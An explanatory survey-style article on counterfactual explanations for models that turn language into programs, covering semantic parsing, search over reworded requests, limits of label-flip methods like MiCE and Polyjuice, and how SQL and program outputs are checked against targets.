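# Counterfactual explanations for models that output programs and other structured results

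## What is a counterfactual explanation of a model that writes programs?

A counterfactual explanation is an input, close to the original, for which the model would have produced the output the user wanted instead. Researchers developed the idea for models that return a score or a class, such as a bank's model for granting loans. It also applies to models that turn ordinary language into programs, where the explanation is usually a reworded request.

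Suppose a user wants a simulated robot to go to a blue ball and types "Go to the blue circle". The command fails because the robot's command language has the word "ball" but not "circle". The user then demonstrates the goal with a path that ends next to the ball, and the system displays the explanation "Go to the blue ball". *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces* (Tolkachev, Zdancewic and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and an algorithm that searches for such sentences. A user who types "Go to the top right" gets the same explanation. That command fails because the command language has no phrase for a corner of the map, though it can describe an object as "on your left" or "behind you".

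### The definition

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out the general definition in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their familiar case is a loan refusal. The bank turned down an applicant with an income of £30,000, and would have lent to the same applicant at £45,000. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, write the definition as a problem of constrained minimisation:

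minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate alternative, f is the model, y′ is the target output (the one the user wanted), and d measures how far apart two inputs are. The condition after "subject to" is the goal constraint. In the loan case, x contains the income of £30,000 and y′ is an offer. Incomes of £45,000, £60,000 and £1 million all satisfy the constraint, and minimising d picks out £45,000. The applicant learns what would have changed the decision without needing to know how f works internally.

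Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, say that a counterfactual explanation answers a "why not" question, while an ordinary explanation answers "why". The usual definition they report requires only the closest input with a different outcome. When there are two possible outcomes, this is equivalent to naming a target. Much current work still takes this form. For example, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has language models edit a text as little as possible to flip their own label for it. But for a model that writes programs, nearly every different outcome is another wrong program, so the formula has to keep the target y′.

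The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, far outside the range of real grades, because it did not adjust for exam scores varying much more than grade averages. Once they scaled each variable by its spread, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. An unrestricted search also gave fractional and negative values to race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. The nearest input that satisfies the constraint may therefore be impossible, so a useful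 explanation must also be plausible, meaning that it resembles inputs that occur in practice.

Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), raising the weight λ until the model's output f(x′) was close enough to the target y′. The squared difference makes sense when the output is a score, but it has no obvious meaning when f(x′) and y′ are programs.

### From utterance to program to denotation

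A semantic parser is a model that turns an utterance, the user's command or question in ordinary language, into a program in a formal language. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, separates this step from execution, in which an executor runs the program in some context and produces a result, called the program's denotation. Liang calls the program a "logical form", and *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) notes that the field uses the two terms interchangeably.

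In Liang's example, the question "What is the tallest mountain in Europe?" becomes a database query that returns Mt. Elbrus. The command "Go to the blue ball" becomes a short program that names an action and an object, and running it produces a sequence of moves. If someone puts the ball in another room, the moves change but the command and the program stay the same. Likewise, one can translate "the largest prime less than 10" into max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)) without working out that the answer is 7.

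The separation matters for explanations because a wrong result can come from either step. The parser may have produced the wrong query, or the query may be right but the database has the wrong height for some mountain. A counterfactual explanation changes only the utterance, so it is the right remedy for parser errors. A reworded question that happened to avoid a wrong database entry would mislead the reader.

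The same scheme applies to code models, which are large language models that write general-purpose code from a prompt. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built a spreadsheet add-in that sends the user's request and a description of the table to the code model Codex, runs the returned Python code, and writes the result into the sheet without showing the user the code.

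A user can specify the target as either a program or its denotation, which is the result of running it. If s′ is a candidate utterance and ⟦π⟧ is the denotation of a program π, the goal constraint can require a particular program, f(s′) = π, or a particular denotation y, ⟦f(s′)⟧ = y. Tolkachev and colleagues define their explanations by denotation, which suits people who cannot read the formal language but can show a path or recognise a correct answer. A denotation is a less specific target, since different programs can share one.

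### Sentences as a search space

When the input is a sentence, the formula doesn't specify which sentences count as candidates (the search space) or how to measure the distance between two of them. Tolkachev and colleagues use a grammar to define the search space and a language model to measure distance.

A context-free grammar is a list of replacement rules. Each rule gives something that may replace a single symbol, whatever stands around that symbol, and a sentence belongs to the language if repeated replacement can produce it from a start symbol. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, publish such a grammar for the robot's command language. A parse tree records the replacements behind one sentence:

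```
Sent
└─ Sent1
   └─ Clause
      ├─ go to
      └─ Descr
         └─ DescrBall
            ├─ Article: the
            ├─ Color: blue
            ├─ ball
            └─ LocSpec: (empty)
```

No rule in the grammar produces the word "circle", which is why the original command has no tree at all.

The depth of a tree is the number of steps on the longest path from the start symbol down to a word. Here it is six, along the path Sent, Sent1, Clause, Descr, DescrBall, Article, "the". Depth measures nesting, not length, so "pick up a yellow key after you open the grey door" also has depth six. A cap on depth matters most when a symbol can reappear inside itself, for instance through a rule that lets a sentence consist of two other sentences. Such a grammar can generate infinitely many sentences, and the cap limits them to a finite set.

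A finite set can still be far too large to search. The robot's grammar has two articles, seven options for colour (six colours or none) and five for location (four phrases or none), which makes 70 descriptions for each of the four types of object. Combining these with the four verbs gives 59,360 single clauses. Joining clauses with "and" gives about 3.5 billion combinations, and joining those with "then" or "after you" gives the 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report. A computer checking a million instructions per second would take nearly 800,000 years to check them all.

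For the distance, Tolkachev and colleagues use a sentence embedding. A pretrained language model (in their case DistilBERT, a compact one) converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement in direction:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. The distance in the formula is one minus the similarity, so it is 0.04 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

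This distance is a rough measure. "Go to the blue box" and "Go to the blue ball" each differ from "Go to the blue circle" by one word, so they may well be equally close to it, and the embedding can't be relied on to distinguish them. The goal constraint can distinguish them if the robot's path to the blue ball would not also count as a path to a blue box.

### Descriptions and repairs

Much of the help people get with generated programs comes as descriptions or repairs rather than counterfactual explanations. A description puts the program into words. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) presents a system that describes several candidate queries and highlights the data behind each, so that a user without technical training can choose the right one. A repair changes the program but not the original request. *Speak to your Parser* (2020) combines the two for SQL, the standard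 database language. The system describes its query in plain language, the user replies with what is wrong, and the system corrects the query. *NL-EDIT* (2021) turns such replies into a sequence of edits to the query. With code models, the feedback often comes from the computer, as in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), where the model receives an error message and returns a corrected function. All of these methods can give the user the right program without helping them phrase the next request.

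Some systems come closer to a counterfactual explanation because they change the input. DualFix, the system in *From Failing to Passing* (2026), rewrites the problem statement after a failure and generates the code again. But it returns the new code and doesn't look for the rewrite nearest to the original statement.

The add-in built by Liu and colleagues comes closest to giving a counterfactual explanation, because it shows the user an utterance. In their worked example, a journalist with a table of astronauts types "calculate average mission length". The code model divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" occurs in the list of missions, which leaves blank cells for astronauts whose missions had other names. The add-in translates that code back into an utterance made of editable steps, one of which mentions the count of "STS". The journalist spots the mistake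 and changes the step to count commas and add one. The displayed utterance is a reliable way to get the result the system has already produced (it worked about 85% of the time in their tests). A counterfactual explanation would instead start from the correct averages and supply the wording that leads to them.

### What such explanations are for

The most obvious use is to teach people how to phrase their requests. Liu and colleagues point out that only a small part of the endless range of possible phrasings works well with a code model, and that people without programming experience have trouble finding it. Wachter and colleagues likewise list, among their aims for explanations, showing a person what to change to get the desired result in future. For this use, people must be able to apply what they learn to later requests, a requirement the formula does not express. Someone who learns to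 write "ball" can use the word in the next command too, but a strange sentence that happens to work once doesn't help with later commands, even if it is very close to the original.

The other use is to find out which parts of the input the model responds to. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, describe a student who had to get a code model to write a function that totals a grocery bill with tax. The first prompt explained the arithmetic correctly, but the code failed some of the tests. The student added a sentence asking for the result to two decimal places, and the new code passed. The two prompts differ only in that sentence, so the missing rounding instruction explains the failure, and the student had in effect found a counterfactual explanation by hand.

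Lucchetti and colleagues took the same approach to a collection of 1,749 prompts by 80 beginners. They replaced one technical term at a time with another that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer", and measured how often the code from two Llama 3.1 models passed the tests before and after. Most effects were small. Some loose terms lowered the pass rate, such as "set" for a list or "print" for "return", but putting the standard term into a prompt that lacked it did not reliably help. Missing information mattered much more. When a student's last prompt contained every fact that the problem required, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. The evidence about wording is stronger because the researchers changed the wording themselves, whereas students who left out a fact may also have written weaker prompts in other ways. The prompts date from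 early 2023, and newer models may fill in more of what a beginner omits. Developers also leave out information. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) lists unspecific requests and missing context about the code base among the common gaps in their prompts.

A counterfactual is most useful for diagnosis when it differs from the original in one place. If the whole sentence changes, nobody can tell which change affected the output. Even then, a counterfactual is evidence only about what it changes. Wachter and colleagues observe that, in their law-school example, a counterfactual that changes a student's race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but one that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, replacing "circle" with "ball" shows that the robot's parser responds to the noun, but not what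 it would have done with a different colour.

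## Why do methods built for sentiment classifiers not carry over?

Most methods that find counterfactual explanations for text work on classifiers, such as a model that labels a film review positive or negative. These label-flip methods edit the text until the classifier gives a different label. Tolkachev and colleagues argue that a semantic parser needs a very different search because it outputs a whole program rather than one of a few labels. They argue this in a couple of sentences and do not try a label-flip method on their parser, so the argument has to be checked against how such methods work.

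### How MiCE edits a text

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes a typical label-flip method. MiCE starts from a text, a fixed classifier and a desired label. A second model, the editor, then rewrites parts of the text using T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a passage.

Before editing any text, MiCE trains its editor to fill gaps to suit a given label. For each training text, it calculates how strongly the classifier's score for the label responds to a small change in each word. It then blanks out the most influential 20% to 55% of the words, puts the label in front of the text, and trains the editor to restore the missing words. After training on enough reviews that begin with "positive" or "negative", the editor fills the same gap differently depending on the label.

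To explain why a review came out positive and not negative, MiCE writes "negative" in front of it and searches for an edit:

1. It blanks out a share of the most influential words, and the editor produces 15 ways of filling the gaps.
2. A binary search over the share, from 0% to 55% in four steps, looks for one just large enough to change the label. More blanks make a flip easier but alter more of the text.
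3. The classifier scores every candidate, and MiCE keeps the three with the highest probability of the desired label. This shortlist is called a beam, and the next round of edits starts from it.
4. The search stops at the first edit that produces the desired label, or after three rounds.

The first round tries up to 60 candidates and each of the two later rounds up to 180, for a total of at most 420. Editing a film review took about 15 seconds on average.

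Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three tasks. The desired label was always the classifier's second choice.

| Task | Possible outputs | Edits that reached the desired output | Size of the edit, as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | 6 topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 4 answers, different for each question | 91.5% | 33.1% |

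The parser's second-ranked program is probably the easiest alternative to reach, so the figures for the two larger tasks may overstate how well the method works. A user may want a program that the parser ranked lower.

In one review full of praise, MiCE changed only the closing score, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. Across the smallest edits, MiCE removed and inserted such scores far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict, which suggests that the classifier relied on them and largely ignored the rest of the text. MiCE can also target a specific output. For a passage about a family's journey, it can look for the edit that changes the answer from "by train" to "on foot", and "by car" would call for a different edit. Label-flip methods can therefore express a target, so their trouble with programs has another cause.

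*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits without using the classifier. It tr trains the language model GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Given "It is great for kids", the trained model produces variations such as "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". A user can ask for one of eight kinds of change, including negation and deletion, but not for a particular label. As the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, the classifier only filters the finished edits.

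Methods built for sentiment classifiers rely on three conditions that all hold less well when the output is a program: ordinary edits to the input often produce the desired output, the classifier supplies a probability that rises as an edit improves, and every label has training examples.

### How often an edit hits the target by chance

A sentiment label is easy to change by accident. Ross and colleagues ran a version of MiCE in which the editor never received a label, in training or during the search. It still flipped the label on 99.4% of film reviews, although its edits were about twice as large (36.9% of the text instead of 17.3%). On this task, giving the editor labels made its edits smaller but hardly affected whether they succeeded.

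Polyjuice's edits also changed labels often, even though they were made without a target label. Crowd workers gave roughly 37% to 60% of the edited sentences a different label from the original, depending on the task. These labels came from people rather than a classifier, and for two of the three tasks Wu and colleagues deliberately chose more originals whose labels were easy to change. Some single-word substitutions changed labels more often. In a task where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, replacing a word like "the" with "no" changed 92.8% of "neutral" predictions to "contradiction".

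These odds can fall sharply when the output is a program, as an invented example shows. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of tries is 1/p. When half of all edits flip a sentiment label, the expected number is two. Now suppose a small command language has 360 single commands, and a program is either one command or two in a row. There are then 360 + 360² = 129,960 programs. If three of them do what the user wants and each edit yields one of the programs uniformly at random, p is 3/129,960 and the expected number of tries is 43,320. A search limited to MiCE's 420 candidates would succeed about 1% of the time.

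Commands are short and every word counts, but a study of 3D objects suggests that this does not make them harder to edit than reviews. *Why Are You Wrong?* (Preintner, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined models that read a description and choose one of two objects, as a robot might when someone asks for the cup with the wide handle. The study took 1,000 descriptions for which three such models had all chosen the wrong object, and looked for a similar description that would have led to the right one. Replacing random nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs succeeded in 94.5% to 99.1% of cases within 620 candidates. The descriptions were short, much like commands to the simulated robot, but the models had only two possible outputs.

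Their own method is a genetic algorithm that starts with 20 altered descriptions, combines parts of the better ones, changes some words at random, and repeats this for 30 generations. Random changes alone had left little room for improvement, so the algorithm raised the success rate only to between 96.5% and 100%. Its main benefit was keeping the descriptions closer to the originals.

When a model has only two possible outputs, a high success rate is weak evidence that a search has found good wording, because even a false description can succeed. In one set of results, the algorithm's most common changes included replacing "thick" with "thin", although the original descriptions were supposed to be accurate. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated between 46% and 76% of the new descriptions "dissimilar" in meaning to the originals. Some changes were still useful because they showed that the models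 tended to connect "small" with an object's width and "short" with its height, so a user who means height should say "short".

The figure of 43,320 tries depends on an assumption that real edits don't satisfy. A parser that turns "go to the red box" into a program will usually turn "go to the blue box" into a very similar one, so small edits mostly lead to nearby programs. It is therefore better to calculate the number of tries from how many words need changing. Suppose a command has six words, replacements come from a vocabulary of 30 words, and each wrong word has exactly one correct replacement. If one word is wrong, a random one-word change fixes the command once in 6 × 30 = 180 tries on average. If two are wrong, a random two-word change must pick the right pair out of 15 and both correct replacements, which takes an average of 15 × 30² = 13,500 tries. Three wrong words take 20 × 30³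 = 540,000. Random edits may therefore be enough when one word is wrong, but they soon become impractical as the number of wrong words grows.

### A score that rises as the edit improves

The last calculation assumed that a search gets no feedback until every word is right. If the search instead makes one random word change at a time and gets feedback on whether each change helped, it takes 60 tries on average to fix the first of three wrong words, 90 to fix the second and 180 to fix the last. That is 330 tries in total, instead of 540,000.

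A classifier's probability provides this kind of feedback. If an edit raises the probability of "negative" from 0.1 to 0.4, the label is still "positive", but MiCE can keep the edit in its beam and build on it. Preintner and colleagues rely on a similar score. For a candidate description u′ of an original u, with p the probability that the model gives to the right object, the genetic algorithm maximises

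fitness = min(2p, 1) − penalty + sim(u, u′)

The penalty is 1 if the model still chooses the wrong object and 0 otherwise, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two descriptions. A failed candidate does better as p approaches one half. Once the model chooses correctly, only similarity to the original matters.

Running a program usually gives no such score. The robot's path either ends next to the blue ball or it does not. If the user wanted the robot to pick up a green key and then go to the blue ball, a command that gets only the first half right fails the check, and so does a command to go to a red box. With only "yes" or "no" as feedback, a search has no basis for building on the first command rather than the second. Other structured outputs can be just as uninformative. A code model may return the same program after an edit, and an optimiser often chooses the same route when its inputs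 change.

MiCE also needs a smooth score to find the influential words, which it does by taking derivatives of the classifier's output. Ross and colleagues note that this works for any model that is differentiable from end to end. A neural parser may be differentiable, but program execution is not, so an outcome such as "the robot stopped next to the ball" has no derivative with respect to the word "circle".

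Tests give slightly more information. If a generated function passes six of ten tests, an edit that brings it to eight looks like progress. But the score is coarse, and a program can pass more tests without getting closer to what the user meant.

### Training examples for every label

MiCE's editor can learn what "negative" means because it trains on many negative reviews. People don't have to label these reviews, because Ross and colleagues found that results were about as good with the classifier's own predictions as with human labels. But the method does need a supply of texts for each label.

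Training examples can be scarce even for classification tasks. *TIGTEC* (2023) criticises Polyjuice for requiring training pairs of original and altered sentences, which do not exist for every task.

For programs, the shortage of examples is nearly total. Tolkachev and colleagues trained their parser on 1,000 utterances paired with programs. Each utterance in their grammar has its own program, so almost every program in the robot's huge command language lacks an example. Letting the parser label more utterances, as the classifier labels more reviews, would not help much, because an utterance that makes the parser produce the target program is already a candidate for the counterfactual explanation.

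### What changes when the target program is known

The case so far treats a program as a label with no parts, and this overstates the difficulty. A neural parser typically builds a program piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece. If the target program π consists of the pieces a₁ to aₙ, its probability given an utterance s is

p(π | s) = p(a₁ | s) × p(a₂ | a₁, s) × … × p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, s)

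Unlike execution, this product gives a score that rises as the utterance gets closer to one that yields the target program. Suppose the robot's target program has three pieces: the action "go to", the object "ball" and the colour "blue". Given "Go to the red circle", a parser might assign them probabilities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.01 (the numbers are invented but realistic), for a product of about 0.0005. For "Go to the blue circle", the colour's probability rises to 0.98 and the product to about 0.05. For "Go to the blue ball", the object's probability rises to 0.97 and the product to 0.94. Only the last utterance yields the right program, but the score shows that the second is closer than the first. The product is also differentiable, so MiCE's way of finding influential words would work again.

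The search can stop once the score, a product of probabilities, exceeds one half. Every factor is then above one half too, so a parser that takes the most probable piece at each step will produce the target. Below one half, the parser may or may not produce the target, so the search has to run it and check.

A program's parts also help with the shortage of examples, because an editor could receive the program as text instead of as a label that must appear in its training data. MiCE already does something like this for reading comprehension, where the answers differ from question to question and so don't form a fixed set of labels. The editor receives the question, all the answer options and the wording of the desired answer, and rewrites the passage to fit. It succeeded 91.5% of the time, or 94.5% when its training used the correct answers instead of the classifier's. This is good evidence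 that an editor can work toward an output that was never a label in its training data. But the classifier had only four answers to choose from, so the result doesn't show that an editor can reach one program among thousands.

An editor that receives a program and writes an utterance for it is a parser in reverse. It can be trained on the parser's data with inputs and outputs swapped, and it may handle a new program if its training data contained the parts in other combinations. Its output needs checking, since it may write "Go to the blue circle" for a program that the parser produces only when the utterance says "ball". The new utterance must also stay close to the user's wording. MiCE keeps every word it has not blanked out, but a reverse parser given only the program has no access to the original request.

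All of this requires somebody to supply the target program, and users who cannot read the formal language can supply only a denotation y. The parser's probability for a denotation is the sum over every program that produces it:

p(y | s) = Σ p(π | s), over all π with ⟦π⟧ = y

Calculating this sum exactly requires finding all those programs, and there may be infinitely many. One can list them up to a size limit, but the list may include programs that produce the right result for the wrong reason.

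In the robot's command language, each program matches exactly one utterance in the grammar, so a known target program completely determines the explanation. There is nothing left to minimise, and the user's original words make no difference. They do matter in the system of Tolkachev and colleagues, because a demonstration can fit several programs and closeness to the original words helps to choose between them.

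### Asking a language model to write the edit

A large language model can edit text for a new task without special training, so it doesn't need examples of every label. Several recent studies use one this way, nearly all on classification.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a text so that a separate classifier gives it a chosen label. After each failed attempt, the language model tries again with feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written criticism. The process stops at the first success. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, 99% to 100% of film reviews changed label, depending on the feedback, compared with 85% to 97.5% of news articles with four possible topics and 52% to 68% of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The sentence-pair task has fewer labels than the news task, so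 the number of outputs cannot be the only source of difficulty. Changing a pair's label requires changing how the two sentences relate, which swapping a few strongly worded adjectives won't usually do.

In other studies, the language model makes a prediction and then writes an edit to the input that should change its own answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* finds that larger models succeed much more often. On film reviews, with a plain request for a minimal edit, the success rate ranged from 3% for a model with one billion parameters to 94% for one with 72 billion. Across the whole study, each doubling in size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the success rate. All of the study's tasks have two possible answers.

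Explanations can be poor even when success rates of this kind are high. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no questions with so few possible inputs that they could try them all and find the true nearest counterfactual. In one task, the model predicts from a person's age and level of education whether their income exceeds $50,000. When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, the seven models' edits changed the prediction 97.14% of the time on average. When they asked for the smallest edit that would work, the average fell to 36.30% because the models made changes that were too small. Under this second request, no model found a nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task.

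The successful edits were often extreme. To raise its own prediction for a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 set every feature to its largest permitted value in 46% of cases: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This works because an edit can overshoot the threshold and still produce the right label. A program has no such threshold, so an extreme edit doesn't help a user who wants the robot to go to the blue ball.

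In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven language models to revise school mathematics problems so that the model's own answer would become a particular number, between 1 and 10 higher than before. When the models solved the revised problems in a fresh conversation, they reached the requested number in 0% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. The same models succeeded in 42% to 99% of cases when they revised film reviews to switch between two sentiment labels, and in 65% to 88% with three labels for financial news. Adding a third label made little difference compared with requiring an exact number.

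One of their examples shows how the edits fail. A box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total, which makes 16 pounds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B for a version with the answer 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which raised the answer only to 22. The correct change was to 3.5 pounds, which can be found by working backwards from 25 (halve it, subtract 2 and divide by 3). An editor that targets a particular program has a similar task, since it must work out which input would produce that program.

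Bad arithmetic may explain part of the gap. When Llama received its revised problem as a new question, it answered 26, which is neither the target nor the correct result. The researchers had asked for final answers without working, so some revisions may have been right even though the models then miscalculated the answer. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much better at mathematics. Even among these older models, Mistral Small went from 0% to over 70% when the researchers had the models first pick out the parts of the problem that determined the answer and then change only those. The other six stayed at 10% or below.

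The results also depended on how the revised problems were checked. When the request for a particular number was still in the conversation, the models gave that number for 17% to 86% of the revised problems, probably because they repeated a number they had just read. A code model that still has the target program in its context could pass the goal constraint in the same way, so the check has to start from a fresh prompt that contains only the reworded request.

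## When does an output count as the one the user wanted?

For every candidate utterance, the search has to decide whether the model's output is the target. With a sentiment label, it only has to compare two words. With a program, the decision depends on how the user states the target. There are four common ways to do so, listed here from the strictest to the loosest:

| Target | What the user supplies | How to check it | Typical error |
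|---|---|---|---|
| The same program text | A program | Compare the two texts | Rejects correct programs with different wording |
| An equivalent program | A program | Show that both programs give the same result on every possible input | None in principle, but no method works for every pair |
| Success on a set of tests | Several inputs, with the right result for each | Run the program on each input | Accepts programs that go wrong only on other inputs |
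| The same denotation | The right result in the case at hand | Run the program once | Accepts programs that give this result by coincidence |

In a column of whole numbers, "age > 34" and "age ≥ 35" select the same people, but a text comparison treats them as different. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) examined a more forgiving comparison that ignores the order of a query's clauses. Across 21 systems that translate questions into SQL, it still wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. In a search for explanations, such an error discards a good rewording and may leave only one that differs more from the original question.

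Equivalence is closer to what people mean by "the right program", but it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can correctly decide it for every pair of SQL queries. Two queries can agree on every database tested and still differ on another, and one such difference is enough to prove that they are not equivalent.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a limited check by using a constraint solver to look for a database, with at most five rows per table, on which the two queries give different results. For example, given the queries "ids above 1" and "ids above 2" and a table with one row, the solver treats the id as an unknown x and finds that the results differ when x = 2. *SpotIt* could handle about 94% to 97% of the query pairs from a standard benchmark, and when it found a difference, it took less than four seconds on average.

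A set of tests W extends the denotation target from one input to several. If y_w is the right result on input w, then ⟦f(s′)⟧_w = y_w must hold for every w in W. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that comparing results can also reject a good answer, for instance because its columns are in a different order. It also notes that many different wrong queries return an empty table, which makes an empty result an especially weak target.

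If the tests include the case at hand, an output that meets one target in the table also meets every target below it. Loosening the target therefore keeps every utterance that already qualified and adds more, so the nearest one either stays the same or is closer to the user's words. This means an explanation can look better simply because its target is looser.

### Two queries with the same answer

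Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, use a table of an athlete's results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", to which the answer is Thailand.

| Year | Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 |
| 2003 | Finland | 1st | 46.69 |
| 2005 | Germany | 11th | 46.62 |
| 2007 | Thailand | 1st | 182.05 |
| 2008 | China | 7th | 180.32 |

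One query takes the rows with a 1st place, picks the last of them and returns its venue. Another takes the same rows but picks the one with the largest time. Both return Thailand, because the last win, in 2007, happened to be in a relay, which takes longer. The second query is a spurious program, meaning that it returns the right result here but does not do what the user meant.

A second table with the same columns separates them:

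| Year | Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Finland | 7th | 46.62 |
| 2003 | Germany | 1st | 180.32 |
| 2005 | China | 1st | 47.12 |
| 2007 | Hungary | 7th | 182.05 |

In this table, the last 1st place is now in China and the slowest is in Germany, so a user who gives "China" as the right answer rules out the spurious query.

Suppose a parser misreads the original question, and the system searches for a rewording that returns Thailand. "Where did the slowest 1st place finish occur?" could satisfy the goal constraint through the spurious query. This rewording differs from the user's question by one word, so it may also rank above a correct one such as "What is the venue of the 1st place with the highest year?" The user would learn to write "slowest" instead of "last" and get a wrong answer from the next table.

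### How many programs fit one answer

Pasupat and Liang wanted to train parsers from questions and answers alone, so they needed every program that produces a given answer. They build programs from small parts with general rules, for example by selecting the rows with a certain value, taking the last of them, or reading a column. The number of programs grows very quickly with program size, but the number of different results grows much more slowly because many programs pick out the same rows and cells.

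Their method therefore groups partial programs of the same type and size by their result. The full table also lists events, and "the last row with a 1st place" and "the first relay row" both pick out the row for 2007. Whatever a rule does next with that row, the outcome is the same for both, so one can stand in for the other. The method makes two passes:

1. It builds the groups up to a size limit, keeps one program in each, and notes which combinations of groups lead to the right answer.
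2. It returns to those combinations and lists all the programs they contain.

The first pass created about 153,000 groups per question, but the second needed only about 2,000 of them. The method finds every program fitting the answer that the rules can build within the size limit. It works only if each rule's result depends only on the results of its parts.

Across 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables, an average of about 25,000 programs per question produced the given answer. To find out how many differed in meaning, Pasupat and Liang made 30 fictitious tables per question by redrawing the cells within each column. They grouped programs that gave the same results on all 30 tables into one class, and found an average of 1,237 classes per question. At most one class can be correct if the question is unambiguous. The correct class contained about 3,000 programs on average, which suggests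 that roughly seven out of eight programs that produce the given answer are spurious. This estimate is crude, since only 252 questions had a known correct program and class sizes varied enormously.

A trained parser would hardly ever produce most of these programs. One takes the year in the last row, subtracts one, and returns the venue for that year, which is again Thailand. The mistakes real parsers make are a better guide to the risk.

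### Test suites for database queries

Zhong, Yu and Klein measured how often real systems' queries pass by coincidence on Spider, a benchmark in which every question comes with a reference query written by an expert. They compare each system's query with the reference on a small set of databases, which they call a distilled test suite. Building it takes three steps:

1. They make small changes to the reference query, such as replacing "age ≥ 34" with "age > 34". This gives an average of 94 neighbour queries, most of which mean something different.
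2. They fill databases with random data and mix in values from the query and close variants, such as 34 and 35.
3. They keep a database only if it separates the reference from some neighbour that the databases kept so far do not.

For instance, a database can separate the two age conditions only if it contains somebody aged exactly 34. Out of 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, an average of 42 per query remained, and these separated over 99% of the neighbours from the reference. Most of the other neighbours were equivalent to the reference. A few did differ from it, but too rarely for the difference to show up. For example, "younger than the average dog" and "no older than the average dog" give different results only if some dog has exactly the average age.

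On average, 6.5% of the systems' queries failed this standard but passed when checked only on the benchmark's own database. For the most complex questions the figure was 11.0%, and it reached 17.6% for one system. Building the suite took about a week on 16 processors. Running the reference queries on it takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

In a search for explanations, computing time is a smaller problem than finding the right result for each database. The suite gets that result by running the reference query, but a user who supplies only an answer has no such query, so somebody would have to work out the right result for each additional database by hand.

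### False passes in current systems

Newer systems still produce wrong programs that pass their check. On BIRD, another SQL benchmark, the best of the ten systems that Klopfenstein and colleagues examined was 71.32% accurate on the official databases. Its accuracy fell to 57.82% once they searched for databases on which its queries and the reference queries return different results. They found such databases for 207 queries that had passed.

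In a sample of 50 passing queries that differed from the reference, the system's query was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference itself was wrong in most of the others. If the sample is typical, about 54 (5%) of the system's 1,094 passing queries were wrong. On the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark, 8 of GPT-5's 57 passing queries differed from the reference, and the solver could analyse only about half of the 57.

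One of the ambiguous questions asks how many male patients with a certain diagnosis did not stay in hospital. One query counts patients and the other counts examinations. Both return 2 on the official database, so a user who gives "2" as the target has not said which count they want.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked two SQL experts to judge two models' answers without seeing the reference queries. The experts considered 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed a distilled test suite to be wrong, but only 36.8% and 36.3% of those that failed it. Defective reference queries, which affected an estimated 17.5% of the questions, explain part of this disagreement. For example, when a question asked for the weight of the youngest dog, the reference query returned the weight of the youngest pet of any kind.

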